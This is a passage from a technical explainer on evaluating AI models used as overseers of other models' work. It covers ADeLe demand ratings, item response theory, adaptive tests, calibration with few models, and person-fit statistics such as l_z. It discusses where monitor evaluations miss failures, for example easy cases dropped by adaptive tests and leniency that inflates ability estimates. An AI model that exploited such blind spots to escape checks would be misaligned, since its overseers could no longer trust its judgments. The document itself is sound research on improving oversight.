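Next, the model being assessed answers all the questions, and the researchers plot its success rate against the demand level for each of the 18 dimensions, producing what they call characteristic curves. A question with a low demand for one ability may be hard for another reason, so at each level they keep only questions on which no other demand is higher. The medical question is rated 2 for identifying relevant information, but they leave it out of that curve because it also requires level-5 knowledge. They keep a question about population whose highest rating is 2.

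They then fit an S-shaped curve and, following item response theory, define the model's ability on that dimension as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, Llama-3.1-405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, correctly answered 62% of the questions dominated by natural-science knowledge, and its ability was 4.3. If the 699 level-5 questions were repeated 500 times, its average accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change this figure either, because it depends only on this model's answers.

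An overseer that succeeds only 50% of the time is of little use. The steepness of the curve determines how far below 4.3 a question's level must be for the model to be reliable. Two curves that both cross 50% at 4.3 could give success rates of 93% and 71% at level 3. Anyone choosing an overseer would therefore need the curves, not just the ability scores. Ability scores above 5 need particular caution because few questions are that demanding. The fit also includes an artificial point, zero success at level 20, which carries half of the total weight.

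Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models that reason at length before answering were better not only at logic and mathematics but also at picking out relevant information and at questions about what other people believe or intend, though only about 300 questions tested this last ability. Small reasoning models shared some of these gains but knew less than large models. A small reasoning model used as an overseer might therefore follow an argument well but accept a false premise.

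### Predicting success on new questions

The last step is to predict whether a model will answer a given question correctly. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, to estimate the probability of success from only the 18 demand levels and the unguessability score. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One was a random forest given a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned to make the same prediction.

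They scored the predictors on AUROC and calibration error. AUROC measures how well a predictor separates successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right has a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. If a predictor gives each question in a group an 80% chance and the model gets 70% of them right, the gap for that group is 0.10. Both measures are necessary because a predictor that gave every question the model's average success rate would have almost no calibration error on similar questions, but could not distinguish the ones the model would get right from the ones it would get wrong.

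The table shows averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Each cell has the AUROC followed by the calibration error.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Summary of words | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
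| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, predictions based on demand levels separated successes from failures about as well as the fine-tuned model's predictions did, and their probabilities were more accurate. Their advantage grew on unfamiliar material, which is the harder and more relevant test because an overseer will often face work unlike anything in its evaluation. Even so, an AUROC of 0.747 means that, given one question the assessed model gets right and one it gets wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time.

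The drop in AUROC on new benchmarks also varied between models. It fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o, but from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models. Predictions on unfamiliar material were therefore least reliable for some of the models that people would have been most likely to choose as overseers.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which is not a measure of accuracy and was calculated on familiar tasks. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUROC was 0.852.

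### How much the separate abilities contribute

A single difficulty rating provides much of the predictive information in the separate scales, but not all of it. In a test described in the supplement to the *Nature* version, GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. A predictor using only this rating had an average AUROC of 0.729 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.839 for one using the full set of demands.

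Zhou and colleagues also tried using only unusualness, length and unguessability, which don't measure any particular ability. These three scales gave an AUROC of 0.742 on familiar tasks and 0.644 on new benchmarks. The other 16 scales alone gave 0.827 and 0.731 respectively, only slightly lower than with all the scales included. So features of the test format predict results fairly well when the format is familiar, while the ability and knowledge scales are more useful on new benchmarks.

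The wide range of questions, from date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, probably also raises ADeLe's AUROC, as it seems to for human ratings of difficulty. An overseer may review a much narrower set, such as hundreds of changes to the same program or answers to the same type of question. One would want to measure ADeLe's AUROC within such a set before relying on it there.

### Limits of the ratings

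Using a language model as the rater is cheap but introduces errors. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of questions and then worked towards a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. The people's agreement with one another, before they reached the consensus, averaged 0.83. This suggests that GPT-4o applied the rubrics about as well as the people did, but both could be wrong about what a question demands of a language model.

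GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models assessed, but it was also the rater, which could have biased the result. When DeepSeek-V3 did the rating instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable, with an AUROC of 0.876, and the average over all models hardly changed. With a much smaller rater, Llama-3.1-8B, the average on familiar tasks fell from 0.839 to 0.803, so the rater does have to be reasonably capable.

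ADeLe also cannot detect uneven performance across near-identical cases, which is a more serious limitation for oversight. Two wordings of the same question would normally get the same ratings, and therefore the same predicted chance of success, even if the model answers one correctly and fails the other. The supplement lists this sensitivity to wording as one source of unpredictability.

The published results also cover only text, and the models are now old. Even o1 had a fair chance of success at level 5, and newer models would presumably have fewer failures to estimate a curve from. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and extending the scales beyond 5, which they can do without changing the existing levels.

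### Inferring abilities from patterns of answers

ADeLe measures abilities that were chosen in advance. Multidimensional item response theory can instead infer the abilities from a table of which models answered which questions correctly. If the models that solve one question also tend to solve another, the two questions probably draw on the same ability. The method estimates each model's level on several abilities, each question's difficulty, and how strongly success on that question depends on each ability.

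*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, applied this approach to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The researchers did not specify what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The analysis found two main dimensions, which they identified as general reasoning and safety. Repeating the analysis from scratch produced the same two dimensions.

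BenchMIRT was then used to predict individual answers that had been withheld from it, and it was right 79% of the time. A simpler method, which assumed that a model would do about as well on each question as on the benchmark as a whole, was right 70% of the time. However, the plain average was slightly better for ranking models by their performance on randomly withheld questions. The extra detail therefore helps predict where a model will fail, but not which model is best overall.

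Two dimensions give little detail for choosing an overseer. Tests of mathematics, graduate-level science and multi-step reasoning all fell mainly under general reasoning, so a model that was good at science but poor at mathematics might not stand out. The underlying abilities may still differ, because the dimensions depend on which benchmarks and models were included. Ten of the 16 benchmarks came from a safety suite, which made a safety dimension likely. The models were all released by March 2025, and a dimension on which they hardly differed would be hard to find, even if newer models differ widely on it.

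Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Beyond Scores*. They listed 35 mathematical abilities, from algebra to finding errors in reasoning, and had a language model label each question with the abilities it required. Experts reviewed the full list and spot-checked 10% of the labels. The researchers then used the answers of 41 models to estimate how strong each model was in each ability. They constrained the statistical model so that a higher ability could never reduce the predicted chance of success.

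Measuring abilities this finely requires many questions. Estimates were unstable for abilities with fewer than ten questions in a benchmark. A model that gets five out of ten right, for example, could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Nineteen of the 35 abilities had more than ten questions in each of three mathematics benchmarks. For 14 of these 19, the estimates from every pair of benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5 across the 41 models.

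Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of stable ability profiles, but it may partly reflect overall strength. Strong models tend to do well at both algebra and geometry on any benchmark, which alone would produce a positive correlation. A stricter test would check whether a model's algebra estimate from one benchmark predicts its algebra performance on another better than its geometry estimate does. If it doesn't, the 35 numbers may add little information beyond a single overall score.

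When they predicted answers to new questions, the AUROC averaged more than 0.81 within a benchmark and between 0.77 and 0.81 from one benchmark to another. Overall accuracy and ordinary one-dimensional item response theory both scored 0.5. This comparison is less impressive than it looks because the difficulty of a new question is unknown, and the researchers set it to the same neutral value for every question. The two simpler methods therefore could not distinguish between questions or score above 0.5. A rating of each question's overall difficulty would have been a fairer baseline.

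### When a profile predicts

An overseer usually judges work that no other model has judged before. Whether a profile of its abilities can predict how well it will judge that work depends on what information about the work the prediction requires in advance.

| Kind of profile | What a prediction for a new case requires |
|---|---|
| Jaggedness profile | Not possible, because it contains only scores for whole tasks |
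| BenchMIRT | Other models' results on the same case |
| Zhang and colleagues' 35 abilities | A list of the abilities the case requires |
| ADeLe | Ratings of the case on the demand rubrics |

BenchMIRT is thus suited to predicting missing results on a test that many models have already taken. It could avoid the need to run a new model on every question, but it has no difficulty estimate for a new case. ADeLe and the method in *Beyond Scores* need only a description of what the case requires, which a language model can supply before the overseer starts, so they may be suitable for deciding which overseer should get each case.

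An ability profile gives rather rough probabilities of success, even when combined with a description of the question's demands. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a simple formula. For each of the 18 dimensions, they subtracted the question's demand from the model's ability and converted the difference into a probability, so that an ability equal to the demand gave 50%. They then combined these probabilities with the chance of guessing correctly, using an average that gives extra weight to low values, because lacking one ability can be enough to cause failure. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.106 on the ADeLe questions. The trained predictor's calibration error on familiar tasks was about a tenth of that.

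A published radar chart of abilities may therefore be enough to rule out an obviously unsuitable overseer, but not to estimate how often a plausible one will be wrong. That estimate requires the model's graded answers to many rated cases, preferably like those it will review. Even then, a low average calibration error may not be enough. If people recheck only cases where the predicted chance of a correct verdict is below 95%, they will miss any errors in the remaining cases, and a predictor can be too optimistic about those while being accurate on average. The published averages do not show whether this happens, and they come from models answering questions, not judging other models' answers.

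## How does item response theory estimate ability and difficulty?

Item response theory (IRT) estimates an item's difficulty from test-takers' answers, whereas ADeLe uses a rubric to rate the item's demands. Psychometricians, including Frederic Lord in the United States and Georg Rasch in Denmark, developed IRT in the 1950s and 1960s for tests taken by people. When researchers apply it to language models, each model is a test-taker and each benchmark question is an item. For an overseer, an item could be a piece of work to review, and the right answer would be the correct verdict on that work.

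### The logistic curve

IRT uses the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is about 0.88 and σ(−2) is about 0.12. The two-parameter model applies this function to the gap between ability and difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply that chance rises as ability passes b. A test-taker one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a = 1 and 95% of the time if a = 3. If a is close to 0, strong test-takers fail the item about as often as weak ones.

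The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every discrimination. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, usually so that abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An ability of 0 then means roughly average for the models in that analysis, so an overseer that scores 1 among weak models might score 0 among stronger ones.

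The Rasch model is the special case in which every item has the same discrimination, usually 1, so that P(correct) = σ(θ − b). The three-parameter model adds a guessing parameter, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))

On a multiple-choice item with four options, c might be about 0.25, since even a very weak test-taker can guess. With c = 0.25, the chance of success when θ = b is 62.5%.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared these versions on eight safety benchmarks, using responses from up to 192 language models. On all eight, the data ruled out equal discrimination across items. Adding a guessing parameter improved the fit on one benchmark by a common criterion and on none by a stricter one, presumably because these benchmarks mostly ask for free-form responses.

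The simpler Rasch model may still be good enough for ranking. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 coding agents on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The two-parameter model fitted the results better than the Rasch model, but the ability estimates from the two models had a correlation of 0.995.

### What the formula assumes

All three versions assume that the items measure a single ability. A model that is strong at mathematics but weak at programming will do better than another model on some items and worse on others, and a single number cannot describe that pattern.

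They also assume that answers are independent once ability is taken into account, so failing one item doesn't change the chance of failing the next for a model of known ability. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, gives the example of several questions about the same reading passage, where one misreading can affect every answer. A test that asks an overseer to review ten changes to the same program could have the same problem. If the formula treats the ten related answers as independent evidence, the ability estimate will look more precise than it is.

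The remaining assumption is that an item has the same difficulty and discrimination for every test-taker. A question that leaked into one model's training data breaks this assumption, because it is easier for that model than for others of equal ability. A tendency to accept or reject work when unsure would also break it. An overseer that accepts when unsure will find sound work easy to judge and faulty work hard, and one that rejects when unsure will find the reverse. If a test puts both kinds of work on one scale, the ability estimate reflects leniency as well as skill. Estimating ability separately on faulty and sound work would be safer, for the same reason that the miss rate counts only faulty outputs.

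Jaggedness is a reason to doubt all three assumptions for language models, but these assumptions are easier to check for models than for people. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a model can answer the same question many times in separate sessions without remembering it, as a person would. Researchers can measure the model's success rate on each item directly and compare it with the formula's prediction.

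When the test-taker is a coding agent, its estimated ability reflects both the model and the scaffold, the program that supplies the model's tools, prompts and retries. Bulut estimated how much each contributes, using the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds appeared in enough different combinations to separate their effects. Models accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 14% and particular pairings for 5%. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 54% to 93% for the models' share. An overseer's ability also depends on its prompt and tools as well as the model, so changing the prompt or tools is a reason to test it again.

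### A six-item test

Suppose a test has six items, each with a discrimination of 1, and their difficulties are already known. A test-taker with θ = 0 would have these chances:

| Difficulty, b | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 92.4% | 81.8% | 62.2% | 37.8% | 18.2% | 7.6% |
| Information | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.149 | 0.070 |

The usual estimate of ability is the value of θ that makes the observed answers most probable. When every discrimination is 1, this is the ability at which the expected number of correct answers equals the actual number. The chances in the table add up to 3, so a test-taker with three correct answers has an estimated ability of 0. Four correct answers give about 1.12 and five give about 2.44. Six correct answers give no finite estimate, because a perfect score always becomes more probable as ability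 increases. To avoid this, researchers often add a prior, an initial assumption that extreme abilities are unlikely.

The estimate is 0 whichever three items the test-taker gets right. Let S be the number of correct answers and B the sum of the difficulties of the items answered correctly. Multiplying the six probabilities together gives:

P(pattern) = exp(θS − B) / D(θ)

D(θ) is the product of 1 + exp(θ − b) over all six items, so it is the same for every pattern of answers. The probabilities of two patterns with the same S therefore differ only through B, which does not depend on θ. Passing only the three easiest items gives B = −4.5, and passing only the three hardest gives B = 4.5. The first pattern is e⁹ ≈ 8,100 times as probable as the second at every ability, so both patterns are most probable at the same ability.

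The ability estimate therefore does not show which items the test-taker failed. If two overseers misjudge the same number of cases, they get the same estimate and the same average score, even if one misjudges only the hardest cases and the other only the easiest. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that, among formulas based on the gap between ability and difficulty, the Rasch model is the only one in which the number of correct answers contains all the information the answers give about ability. Treating a plain average as a complete measure of ability implicitly assumes that model. Person-fit statistics such as l_z recover some of the lost information by measuring how improbable the pattern of correct and incorrect answers is.

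The two-parameter model lets discrimination vary between items, but on a fixed test, a hard item still earns no more credit than an easy one with the same discrimination. This is because the ability estimate depends on the sum of the discriminations of the items answered correctly, regardless of their difficulties. Difficulty matters when test-takers answer different items, because the same number of correct answers then indicates more ability on a harder set.

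A guessing parameter does make the ability estimate depend on which items were correct, but not in a helpful way. If c = 0.25 for all six items, passing only the three easiest gives an ability of about −0.29. Passing only the three hardest gives no finite estimate, because that pattern of answers becomes more probable as ability decreases. A model that can reliably solve hard problems but makes mistakes on easy ones would therefore be scored as a weak model that guessed well.

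### Information and adaptive tests

The precision of an ability estimate depends on Fisher information, which measures how much an answer to an item narrows the range of plausible abilities. In the two-parameter model, an item's information is a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the chance of success. Information peaks at a²/4 when the item's difficulty equals the test-taker's ability. The standard error of the estimate is approximately 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

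For the six-item test, the information at θ = 0 is about 0.91 and the standard error is about 1.05, so the 95% interval runs from about −2.1 to 2.1. On an item of difficulty 0, abilities in that range correspond to success rates from 11% to 89%, so we learn very little about ability from six answers. Reducing the standard error to 0.3 would take about 74 items with the same spread of difficulties, but only 45 if every item's difficulty matched the test-taker's ability.

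Adaptive testing uses this difference to choose items. It starts from a provisional estimate of the test-taker's ability and gives the item that is most informative at that level. It then re-estimates ability from all the answers so far and chooses the next item in the same way. The next item is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The test stops after a fixed number of items or once the standard error is small enough.

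In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues used this method to track six language models during their initial training. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of the items in six benchmarks from the answers of 102 other models, then compared adaptive tests with tests of randomly chosen items. The table shows two measures, and lower is better for both. Rank error is the gap between a model's rank as predicted from one benchmark and its actual rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much a model's result changed from one stage of training to the next.

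| Items in the test | Random items, plain accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Adaptive items, IRT ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 / 29.0 | 14.1 / 18.2 | 10.1 / 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 / 19.1 | 11.1 / 15.7 | 8.8 / 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 / 19.8 | 10.6 / 17.8 | 8.7 / 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 10.9 | 8.3 / 4.9 |

*Each cell gives rank error, then fluctuation.*

Most of the improvement in rank error came from using IRT ability instead of accuracy, and most of the reduction in fluctuation came from choosing items adaptively. With 500 items, the difference in rank error almost disappeared. The number of items needed also varied as a model improved. On one benchmark, a test that stopped at a set level of precision needed about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

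Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 2026) applied the same method to six safety benchmarks. They measured how closely a short test's ranking of ten models matched the full benchmark's ranking, where 1 means the rankings are identical. None of the ten models had been used to estimate the item parameters. For each benchmark, the table shows the shortest adaptive test they tried that reached 0.90. No test reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, so the table shows the longest one they tried.

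| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Adaptive | Random | Fixed set from all difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| WMDP (Bio) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

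The saving was 99.9% on AIR-Bench, but random selection did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench. One possible reason for the SafetyBench result is that only 19 models were available to estimate the properties of its 11,435 items, although 19 models were enough for a useful adaptive test on WMDP.

Other researchers have found similar savings. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed only about ten adaptively chosen items on several safety benchmarks. In Bulut's analysis of coding agents, abilities estimated from 25 adaptively chosen tasks correlated at 0.98 with those estimated from all 500. That figure may be slightly too high, because the task difficulties were estimated partly from the same agents' results.

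IRT can also separate models with almost the same score, but not very precisely. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models handled more than 95% of the items safely, and Spagliardi and colleagues estimated their abilities at 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 99.9% on 1,000 items has failed one. If every item has a discrimination of 1, the information at that model's ability is about 1, and so is the standard error. One more failure could noticeably lower the estimate.

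### The failures that an efficient test skips

An adaptive test saves effort by leaving out items with predictable results. For example, if a model has an ability of 2 and an item has a difficulty of −2.5 and a discrimination of 1, the formula gives the model a 98.9% chance of success. The item therefore provides only about a twenty-third as much information as one of difficulty 2. But the 98.9% is a prediction based on the model's other answers. If the model fails one in five items of this kind, a test that never includes them will not reveal it.

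In the earlier example, Overseer A misjudged only hard cases and Overseer B misjudged only easy ones. An adaptive test would soon give Overseer B hard cases. It would get them all right and probably finish with a much higher ability estimate than Overseer A, even though Overseer A is more useful when people recheck the hard cases.

Adaptive tests also avoid items with low discrimination, because information depends on the square of a. This often helps keep out mislabelled items. Hofmann and colleagues checked their tests against a list of known errors in MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark. A random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive set. The disadvantage is that adaptive tests also avoid sound questions that capable models fail as often as weak ones do. The question about the pen that got full of ink might be an example.

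It can be difficult to tell from the answers alone whether an item is faulty or tests a separate skill. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a search for faulty questions in nine benchmarks, which looked for items that did not fit with the rest of the test. At best, experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty. The other eight had unusual answer patterns for some other reason. The textbook recommends inspecting such items before deleting them, because they may test a separate skill. For an overseer, they may be among the most useful items in the test.

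Items that every model passes are usually removed even earlier. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed them because they don't help distinguish between the models in the group. Spagliardi and colleagues applied a variance cutoff when building their fixed sets. With at most 82 models, this cutoff excluded only items that every model passed or every model failed. Removing these items makes sense when the aim is to rank those models, but a new overseer might fail an item that all earlier models passed, and a test without that item would not detect the failure.

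A test can keep some easy items while losing little accuracy. One of Spagliardi and colleagues' fixed sets drew equally from each quarter of the difficulty range. Its rankings were only slightly less accurate than the adaptive test's on Anthropic Red Team and WMDP, and more accurate on SafetyBench (last column of the table). Within each quarter, however, the procedure still favoured items that made the ability estimates more precise. To find unexpected failures, a tester would do better to add a random sample of easy items to the adaptive test and report the results separately.

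### Many items and few models

Researchers must estimate the item properties, which have been treated as known so far, from a table of which models answered which items correctly. This step is called calibration. Adding items to the table makes the estimates of the models' abilities more precise, but the precision of an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depends mainly on how many models have answered it.

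Tests for people often have thousands of test-takers. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a traditional recommendation of at least 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model. Language model studies often have far fewer. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues) estimated the properties of 41,871 items from the answers of 12 models.

Twelve answers give little information about an item's difficulty, even in the most favourable case, where the item's discrimination is known to be 1 and each model's ability is known exactly and equals the item's difficulty. In that case, each answer contributes 0.25 to the information about the difficulty.

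| Models that answered the item | Smallest possible standard error of its difficulty |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

With 12 models, the standard error is more than half the standard deviation of the models' abilities. Items with higher discrimination need fewer answers, but in a real calibration the discriminations and abilities are uncertain too.

Having only a few models can also make the estimates diverge. If all the stronger models pass an item and all the weaker ones fail it, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step, and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. If every model passes, the estimated difficulty keeps falling. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* gives an example with 15 models, where the two-parameter model did not converge, even with a penalty on unusual discriminations, and produced difficulties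 from −31.9 to 25.2. The one-parameter version converged and preserved the ranking of the 15 models.

Priors help keep the estimates within a reasonable range. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this by splitting their models in half and calibrating the items separately on each half. They picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked them in the other. These items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench without priors, compared with 68% and 76% with priors.

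Even these better figures matter for adaptive tests, which select items with high estimated discrimination and so will include some whose estimates are too high by chance. If the true discriminations are 68–76% of the estimates, the true standard error of a model's ability estimate is roughly 1.3 to 1.5 times the reported one.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that querying the same model repeatedly reduces the noise in its results but does not add an independent test-taker. Closely related models may not be fully independent either, so a leaderboard with many versions of the same few models provides less evidence than one with the same number of unrelated models.

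*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution. It replaces right-or-wrong scores with the model's probability of answering correctly, taken either from the model's internal probabilities or from repeated attempts. In the paper's simulations, this reduced the number of models needed for calibration by a factor of 30 to 60, to as few as two. Two models can be enough because each item has two unknown properties, and both can be calculated from accurate success rates for two models of different known abilities.

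But the simulated models followed the IRT formula exactly, apart from noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Estimating a 50% success rate that precisely would take about 2,500 attempts per item. Real models can also have unusual strengths and weaknesses on particular items. If the calibration uses only two models and one has such a weakness, it will wrongly count the weakness as a property of the item, however many times the model answers.

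### How reliable are the estimates?

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested the estimation methods themselves in a simulation study published in July 2026. They took item properties and distributions of ability from six widely used benchmarks, then generated artificial answers under three common IRT models. Because they knew the true values behind these answers, they could check how well each method recovered them. The study covered 18,000 conditions and four methods:

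- Marginal maximum likelihood estimates the item properties by averaging over an assumed distribution of abilities.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many sets of plausible values for the abilities and item properties.
- Variational inference approximates the range of plausible values with a simpler distribution, which is faster to compute.
- A neural pseudo-Siamese estimator uses one neural network for the models and another for the items. *Lost in Benchmarks?* introduced this method.

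No method suited every case. The classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The methods that scale to them could give unreliable item properties, and even unreliable rankings of models, when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where a group may consist of a few very strong models and a cluster of weak ones. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) had found variational inference to be as accurate as Markov chain Monte Carlo and orders of magnitude faster, but the new results suggest that this does not always hold for small or unusual groups of models.

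The simulated answers also came from IRT models, so they were guaranteed to fit the formula's assumptions about items and answers. Real language models may violate those assumptions, and estimates based on their answers could be worse.

Some published calibrations therefore deserve more trust than others. Hofmann and colleagues used 102 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 192, and Kordi and colleagues used more than 4,000, all of which are a much better basis than 12. The distribution of abilities matters as well as the number of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) chose models from across the range of ability and, on some benchmarks, repeated the analysis with one model left out at a time. Leaving models out this way can show whether the results depend on a single model, but not whether a different group of models would give the same difficulty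 estimates.

A calibration can also become outdated. Hofmann and colleagues note that every item none of the original models solved receives the same maximum difficulty. A stronger new model will quickly reach these items, and their difficulty scores don't show which are harder. They recommend updating the calibration regularly with results from new models.

Researchers can check their own calibration by simulating answers from the estimated values, with the same number of models, and seeing whether a new analysis recovers those values. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues recommend this check and found poor recovery of item properties with 30 test-takers. Bulut also simulated leaderboards similar in design to the one for coding agents, with about 27 to 54 runs in most conditions. The estimated abilities correlated with the true ones at 0.99, and the estimated difficulties at 0.96. These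 better results are probably due in large part to the use of a Rasch-type formula, which has no discriminations to estimate.

Even a correlation of 0.96 leaves a typical error of about 0.4 in each difficulty estimate, given how widely the simulated difficulties varied. That may not matter for ranking models, because errors on individual items tend to cancel out over a long test. It matters more for judging whether an overseer has failed an item it should have found easy. If the calibration rates a hard item as easy, an ordinary failure on it will look like a sign of jaggedness.

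## How does a person-fit statistic flag an inconsistent pattern of answers?

On the six-item test, someone who passes only the three easiest items gets the same ability estimate as someone who passes only the three hardest. A person-fit statistic distinguishes the two by measuring how well each pattern of answers matches the IRT model's predictions. Psychologists developed these statistics to find people whose test scores might be misleading, for example because they had copied some answers. The same statistics could also help find an overseer that misjudges easy cases while getting hard ones right.

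### Counting Guttman errors

The simplest method counts the pairs of items in which the test-taker passed the harder one and failed the easier one. Each such pair is called a Guttman error, after the sociologist Louis Guttman. On a six-item test, someone who passes only the three easiest items makes no errors, while someone who passes only the three hardest makes nine, the maximum for three passes, because each item passed is harder than each item failed.

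Overseers A and B from the earlier example, which each judged 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, are equally far apart. Overseer A failed only hard cases, so it has no Guttman errors. Overseer B failed 100 easy cases and passed all 100 hard ones, so it has 100 × 100 = 10,000.

Counting Guttman errors requires only a ranking of the items by difficulty. The maximum count depends on how many items there are and how many the test-taker passed, so the free R software described in *Package 'PerFit'* also offers a normed version. In both versions, failing an item slightly easier than one you passed counts as much as failing one that is far easier. Even if the Rasch model holds, people who get three of the six items right make 0.9 Guttman errors on average, so some errors are normal.

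### Deriving l_z

The statistic l_z takes the distances into account. It starts from the log-likelihood of the answers, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole pattern. If xᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Pᵢ is the model's chance of success on item i, then:

l = Σ [xᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

A very negative value of the statistic means an improbable pattern of answers, but the normal value depends on the examinee's ability. *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices* (Drasgow, Levine and Williams, 1984) shows this with answers to an 85-item verbal section of the SAT, the American college admission test. The average was about −36 for the weakest examinees, −42 for those about one standard deviation below the mean and −30 for the strongest. A value of −42 was therefore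 ordinary for examinees one standard deviation below the mean but very low for the strongest.

Their solution was to compare each person's log-likelihood with the values the model predicts at that person's ability. The expected value weights the two possible outcomes on each item by their probabilities:

E(l) = Σ [Pᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

On any one item, the outcomes differ by ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)), the log-odds of success. The variance of a quantity with two possible values is the squared gap between them times Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ). Because the model treats answers as independent, the variances add up:

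Var(l) = Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ) [ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ))]²

The person-fit statistic is the difference between the actual and expected values, in standard deviations:

l_z = (l − E(l)) / √Var(l)

For the six-item test at θ = 0, the expected log-likelihood is −2.81 and the standard deviation is 1.29. The table shows three patterns with three correct answers each. The last column is the share of people with three correct answers who would produce that pattern if the Rasch model held.

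| Items passed | Guttman errors | Log-likelihood | l_z | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easiest | 0 | −1.51 | 1.0 | 53% |
| Second, third and fourth easiest | 3 | −4.51 | −1.3 | 2.7% |
| Three hardest | 9 | −10.51 | −6.0 | 0.007% |

A strongly negative l_z means that the pattern is less consistent than the model predicts, and a positive one means it is more consistent.

The numerator of l_z can also be written as Σ (xᵢ − Pᵢ) ln(Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)), which shows how much each answer contributes. When every discrimination is 1, the log-odds are θ − b, so a failure lowers l_z more the further the item's difficulty lies below the test-taker's ability. An item with a 50% chance of success contributes nothing, because ln 1 = 0. Adaptive tests mostly choose items close to that point, so l_z can detect little inconsistency in them unless the tester adds some easy items.

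### Why six items are too few

Treating l_z as a standard normal variable, for which values below −2.33 occur 1% of the time, is safe only on long tests. With three correct answers out of six, for example, l_z can range from −6.0 to 1.0, so its distribution has a long lower tail.

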